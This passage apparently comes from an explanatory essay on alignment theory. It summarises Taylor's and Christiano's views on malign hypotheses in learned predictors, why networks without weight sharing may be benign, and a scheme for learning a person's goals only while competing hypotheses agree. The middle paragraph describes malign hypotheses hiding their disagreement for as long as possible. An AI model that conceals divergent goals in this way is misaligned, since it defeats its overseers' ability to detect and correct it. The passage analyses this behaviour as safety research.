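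Taylor also reported Christiano's view that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. Each step of the calculation in these networks has its own weights, so for any extra reasoning, training has to set many more weights correctly. Today's language models reuse the same weights for every word, so they don't have this protection. Taylor hoped that a similar argument might extend to some networks that do share weights, but didn't have one.

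The commenter's other suggestion resembles Cohen's program. Designers would first bring the honest hypothesis close enough in probability to its malign rivals, for example by letting hypotheses refer to the predictor's own code without adding much length. The system would then learn a person's goals only for periods when the hypotheses agree about that person's behaviour, and heavily discount other periods. The malign hypotheses lose probability each time the person acts when the hypotheses disagree, so the commenter expected them to postpone any disagreement as long as possible. The system would learn only the person's goals for the near future, which Taylor thought acceptable if people planned to use it as a step towards a better system.

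Christiano's scheme needs none of this theory. A claim that Earth is a zoo would have to appear in Z in words, and most people would give it a tiny prior. This protection works only against claims that look strange, and the false sentence about gene therapies doesn't look strange. It also depends on people being right to dismiss the zoos. The commenter on Taylor's post doubted that they are, and readers of Christiano's companion essay similarly doubted that people should dismiss simulators.
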